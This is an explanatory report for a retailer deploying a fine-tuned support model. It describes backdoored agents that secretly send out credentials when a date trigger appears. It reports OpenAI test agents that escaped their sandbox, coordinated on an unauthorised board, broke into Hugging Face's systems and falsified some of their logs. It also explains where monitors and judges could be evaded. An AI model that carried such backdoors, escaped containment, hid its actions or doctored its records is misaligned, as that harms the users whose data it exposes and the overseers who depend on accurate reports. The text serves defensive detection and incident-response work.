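*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) built agents with this kind of trigger. The study started from two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and 3,181 invented conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by running commands. It trained the models on two versions of each conversation. One had a date before 2026. The other had a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent the machine's stored credentials to a nonexistent outside address.

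Three variants of the training at each size produced six poisoned models. All six made the harmful call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on no more than 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. In 95% to 97% of cases, they made it alongside the call the user wanted, so the user got the expected result. At temperature zero, the models' most predictable setting, none of the replies mentioned the harmful call.

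Pallakonda and colleagues unintentionally trained the models to leave the harmful call out of their replies. They had copied the replies in the poisoned conversations from the clean versions, where there was no harmful call to mention. When they added the same call to an original model's history, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. A customer-service manager who reads only the replies therefore could not notice this backdoor.

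Benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either. The larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 points of the original across 18 benchmarks. The smaller ones scored about 6 points below the original, but a clean model with the same training lost about 7, so a buyer would have blamed the drop on fine-tuning.

In 161 further training runs on the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced the backdoor, while about 1,000 or more commonly did. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the harmful call without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect.

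Four training runs with the same data ended with almost identical losses, yet the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. So the retailer couldn't tell from its own fine-tuning records whether poisoned tickets had created a backdoor.

### Four ways to look for it

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods, which differ mainly in the access they require.

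| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The tool calls, and the conversation for those it flags | Caught every harmful call, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Separated all six poisoned models from the clean ones |
| Weight audit | The parent model, the training recipe and the means to train a clean model for comparison | Found larger changes in the poisoned models, by a margin that varied |
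| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and the same clean model | No reliable difference |

The monitor is the only one of the four that the retailer could use with a rented model, provided the retailer's own application runs the tools.

Probing works because a poisoned model at high temperature sometimes makes the harmful call even without the trigger. The tester sends ordinary requests and counts these calls. At a temperature of 2.0, the six poisoned models made the call on 2.1% to 4.1% of such requests, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. A threshold of 0.5% over 3,000 answers was enough to distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

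However, the researchers counted the calls by searching for an address they already knew. They suggest that their monitor's classifier could recognise the calls, but haven't tested it on other harmful calls. The classifier alone would probably struggle, because it wrongly flags about 16% of legitimate calls, which is several times the rate at which the harmful calls occur. The retailer might do better to look for an unexpected call that recurs across unrelated requests, since a call made 2% of the time would appear about 60 times in 3,000 answers. It can also run its ordinary tests with the date set to each of the next few years, which takes very little effort but finds only date triggers.

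The weight audit measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. For each tensor, it compares the suspect's weights with the parent's:

KS = max over x of |F_suspect(x) − F_parent(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of the tensor's weights that are no greater than x. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the auditor also trains a clean model in the same way and compares the largest KS values. The poisoned models' values were 2.20 times the clean model's at the smaller size and 1.46 times at the larger.

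Part of that gap came from longer training. After the same number of steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the 1.3 threshold that Pallakonda and colleagues propose. A comparison of activations still separated the larger models but barely separated the smaller ones. With only one clean model at each size, nobody knows how much these values vary by chance. An outside auditor would also have to trust the publisher's account of its training, which a dishonest publisher could falsify.

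The four alignment benchmarks covered truthfulness, bias and unnecessary refusals. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one, and on the refusal test, poisoned models did slightly better than clean ones. Such tests average scores over ordinary questions, and the backdoor affected almost none of the answers to those.

### A classifier followed by a judge

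The monitor checks separately whether a tool call looks dangerous in itself and whether the user's request justifies it. Only the second check requires access to the conversation.

1. The application holds each proposed call before running it.
2. A small classifier, with 66 million weights, reads the tool's name and arguments. It rates the call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds.
3. The application runs safe and warning calls immediately.
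4. A judge, here a language model with 2 billion weights, reads the conversation before each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it.
5. The application blocks the call if the judge objects or gives an unreadable answer.

The researchers trained the classifier on 11,671 tool calls that another language model had written and labelled. None contained the harmful call from the experiment. They then tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 harmful.

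| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Judge reads critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Judge reads warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5-nano as judge, critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Smaller judge, critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

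Giving the judge more calls to review made the results worse. The classifier had already rated every harmful call critical, so the extra calls were all legitimate, and the judge wrongly blocked some of them. The smallest judge approved two harmful calls that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user was asking about cloud credentials, which made the call look relevant.

The monitor's detection rate was perfect, but Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that all 3,181 harmful calls were the same call in different conversations. The result therefore shows that the monitor recognised one attack in many settings. The classifier gave every copy practically the same score, 0.9969 out of 1. A threshold of 0.99 would have caught them all and cut the classifier's false positive rate to 5%, while a threshold of 0.999 would have missed them all. Nobody has tested how well the monitor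 catches a variety of harmful calls.

A backdoor might make the support system request an ordinary refund for the wrong customer. The classifier could easily rate that call safe, and the call would then never reach the judge. The retailer should therefore send every refund above a small amount to the judge or to an employee, whatever the classifier's rating. The judge would also read the customer's email, so an attacker could put instructions for the judge in it. Ordinary code that checks whether the order is eligible for a refund isn't vulnerable to such instructions.

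### What the false alarms would cost

The classifier alone would raise 1,635 false alarms per 10,000 legitimate calls, and the two-stage monitor would raise 173. If each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails leads to three tool calls, the classifier would raise 4,905 false alarms a month and the two-stage monitor 519. At five minutes per alarm, employees would spend about 409 hours a month reviewing the classifier's false alarms, or 43 hours reviewing the two-stage monitor's. Customers would also wait longer for legitimate refunds that the monitor blocked.

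If there were one harmful call for every 10,000 legitimate ones, only about 0.6% of alarms would be real, even if the monitor caught every harmful call. In the experiment, 96% of alarms were real because almost a third of the calls were harmful.

The same mix also raises the reported delay, because the classifier sent 42.9% of calls to the judge and most of those were harmful. If almost all traffic were legitimate, it would send about 16%, and the average delay would fall from 520 milliseconds to roughly 200.

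These rates come from commands for software work. The retailer's system has only a few tools and uses them in similar ways every day, so its false positive rate could be very different. The retailer can measure that rate by running the monitor for two weeks without blocking anything, then reading the calls it would have stopped.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack.

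Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to a system that uses language models to sort through security records. The system flagged the attack after correlating several signals, none of which had exposed it alone. The attacking agents had moved through internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

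OpenAI had received signals much earlier. Its technical report describes these:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
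| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal package service, which the agents had overloaded | Responders found that someone had taken control of the service, shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

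The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI recognised its part about a week later. Before that, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident affected its data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signals. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The monitoring tool succeeded in raising the June alert, and people correctly identified which test had caused it. But they let the test continue, and leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board.

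The retailer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an employee traces a strange tool call to the support model and closes the alert because the source is known, monitoring has done very little good. Someone needs the authority to switch off the refund tool, and clear instructions to keep it off until the call is explained.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI is increasing its monitoring and will alert staff within 30 minutes. Faster alerts would help with the July events, but the June decision was a different kind of failure.

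### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the actions came from logs on an outside machine the agents had used. The investigators' record was so detailed partly because the agents left these logs behind.

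Hugging Face's records helped limit the estimate of the damage. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, a database's audit log recorded no changes by the compromised machines, and network records showed no bulk copying of its data. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left the system.

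OpenAI and Hugging Face held different parts of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server, and these matches connected the two investigations.

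Investigators also drew different conclusions about motive from the records. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their evidence was better suited to judging motive, but a small part of the activity was missing from it. With about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a system should write its logs where its agents can't alter them.

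Hugging Face used language models to analyse its log in hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters on hosted models blocked the attack material. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials within the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume their tools will accept real attack material. The retailer can check this in an afternoon by giving its chosen tool a few malicious emails from its tests.

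### What to do with a newly discovered flaw

Suppose the retailer's investigation shows that the fine-tuned model approves any refund when an email contains a certain phrase. The first step is to save this case and variations of the phrase as regression tests.

OpenAI's experience shows why the test should cover the outcome as well as the particular flaw. After the events of 5 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of its package service. Within days, the agents had reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software. A test that only repeated the first attack would have found no problem. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the systems around it during this kind of test. In that evaluation, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

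The retailer should next find every system that has the same flaw. It can use the bill of materials to find the systems that use this model or a descendant of it, and search the logs for earlier appearances of the phrase. Even a well-resourced company can miss something in this search. OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, then found another, little-used version and shut it down on the 29th. It also reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour.

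Running the same test on assistant-8b and on base-8b shows how far up the supply chain the flaw goes. If only the fine-tuned model fails, the retailer should search its ticket archive. If assistant-8b fails too, the retailer should tell ExampleLab. A useful report contains the commit and file hashes, the settings, a short conversation that reproduces the fault, and the number of failures and attempts. It should leave out customers' real emails.

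Reporting flaws to the software's developer protects other users. OpenAI told JFrog, the package service's developer, about the first flaw on 6 July, and later helped it reproduce the problems and check the repairs. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a new version credit OpenAI staff with eight vulnerabilities.

A deliberate backdoor is harder to report because the publisher may have planted it, and a private message could give the publisher time to delete the evidence. If the flaw looks deliberate, the retailer should save a copy of the repository and contact Hugging Face before the publisher.

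### Privacy and retention

A complete log of the support system would hold customers' names, addresses and complaints, and possibly passwords they had sent by mistake. Attackers would find it valuable, and curious employees might be tempted to read it. Storage would cost little, since 10,000 emails a month at 20 kilobytes per record take up about 200 megabytes.

Storing only hashes would protect the text but make many investigations impossible, because nobody can search a hash for a trigger phrase. Masking is a better compromise. The application can give each customer their own invented name and use it throughout the log, so that employees can still follow one customer's emails. Masking may occasionally hide the words that triggered a fault, for example if the trigger is a surname.

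How long to keep the records depends on how long a flaw can go unnoticed. In OpenAI's case, the earliest relevant activity was on 8 May, 73 days before it connected its agents with the intrusion. If it had kept records for only 30 days, the logs from May would have been gone by then. A reasonable arrangement for the retailer would be:

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Versions, hashes and settings | As long as the system is in use, and some time afterwards |
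| Tool calls with personal details masked | One year |
| Full emails and replies | 90 days, with access for a few named employees |
| Everything connected with an incident | Until the investigation and any legal claims end |

The first row contains almost no personal data and shows whether the retailer ever used the affected model, which is the most common question after a warning. The ninety-day period is a judgement, and a retailer that handles medical products might choose a shorter one. A backdoor could stay inactive for longer than any of these periods, but the harmful call would appear in the current logs when it activated.

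### The provider's view and the customer's own

If the retailer rented its model, the provider would see requests from many customers at once. If an attacker emailed the same hidden instruction twice to each of 1,000 shops, an employee at any one shop might ignore the two odd emails, but the provider would see 2,000 copies of the same text.

The provider doesn't know which orders qualify for a refund under the retailer's policy. If the retailer's application runs the tools, the provider may see the model's request for a refund without learning whether the payment went through. It also can't see connections that other software on the retailer's server opens. The retailer's payment records are the best evidence of improper refunds, so the retailer should keep them even if the provider offers monitoring.

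The wider view reduces privacy, because the provider has to read or automatically scan emails from all those shops' customers, and a break-in at the provider could expose all those emails. The retailer can ask how long the provider keeps the text, who may read it, and whether it can obtain its own records after an incident. It can also pass on a file hash, a trigger phrase or a suspicious web address without sharing any emails, much as a few matching credentials and an account name were enough to connect the investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face.
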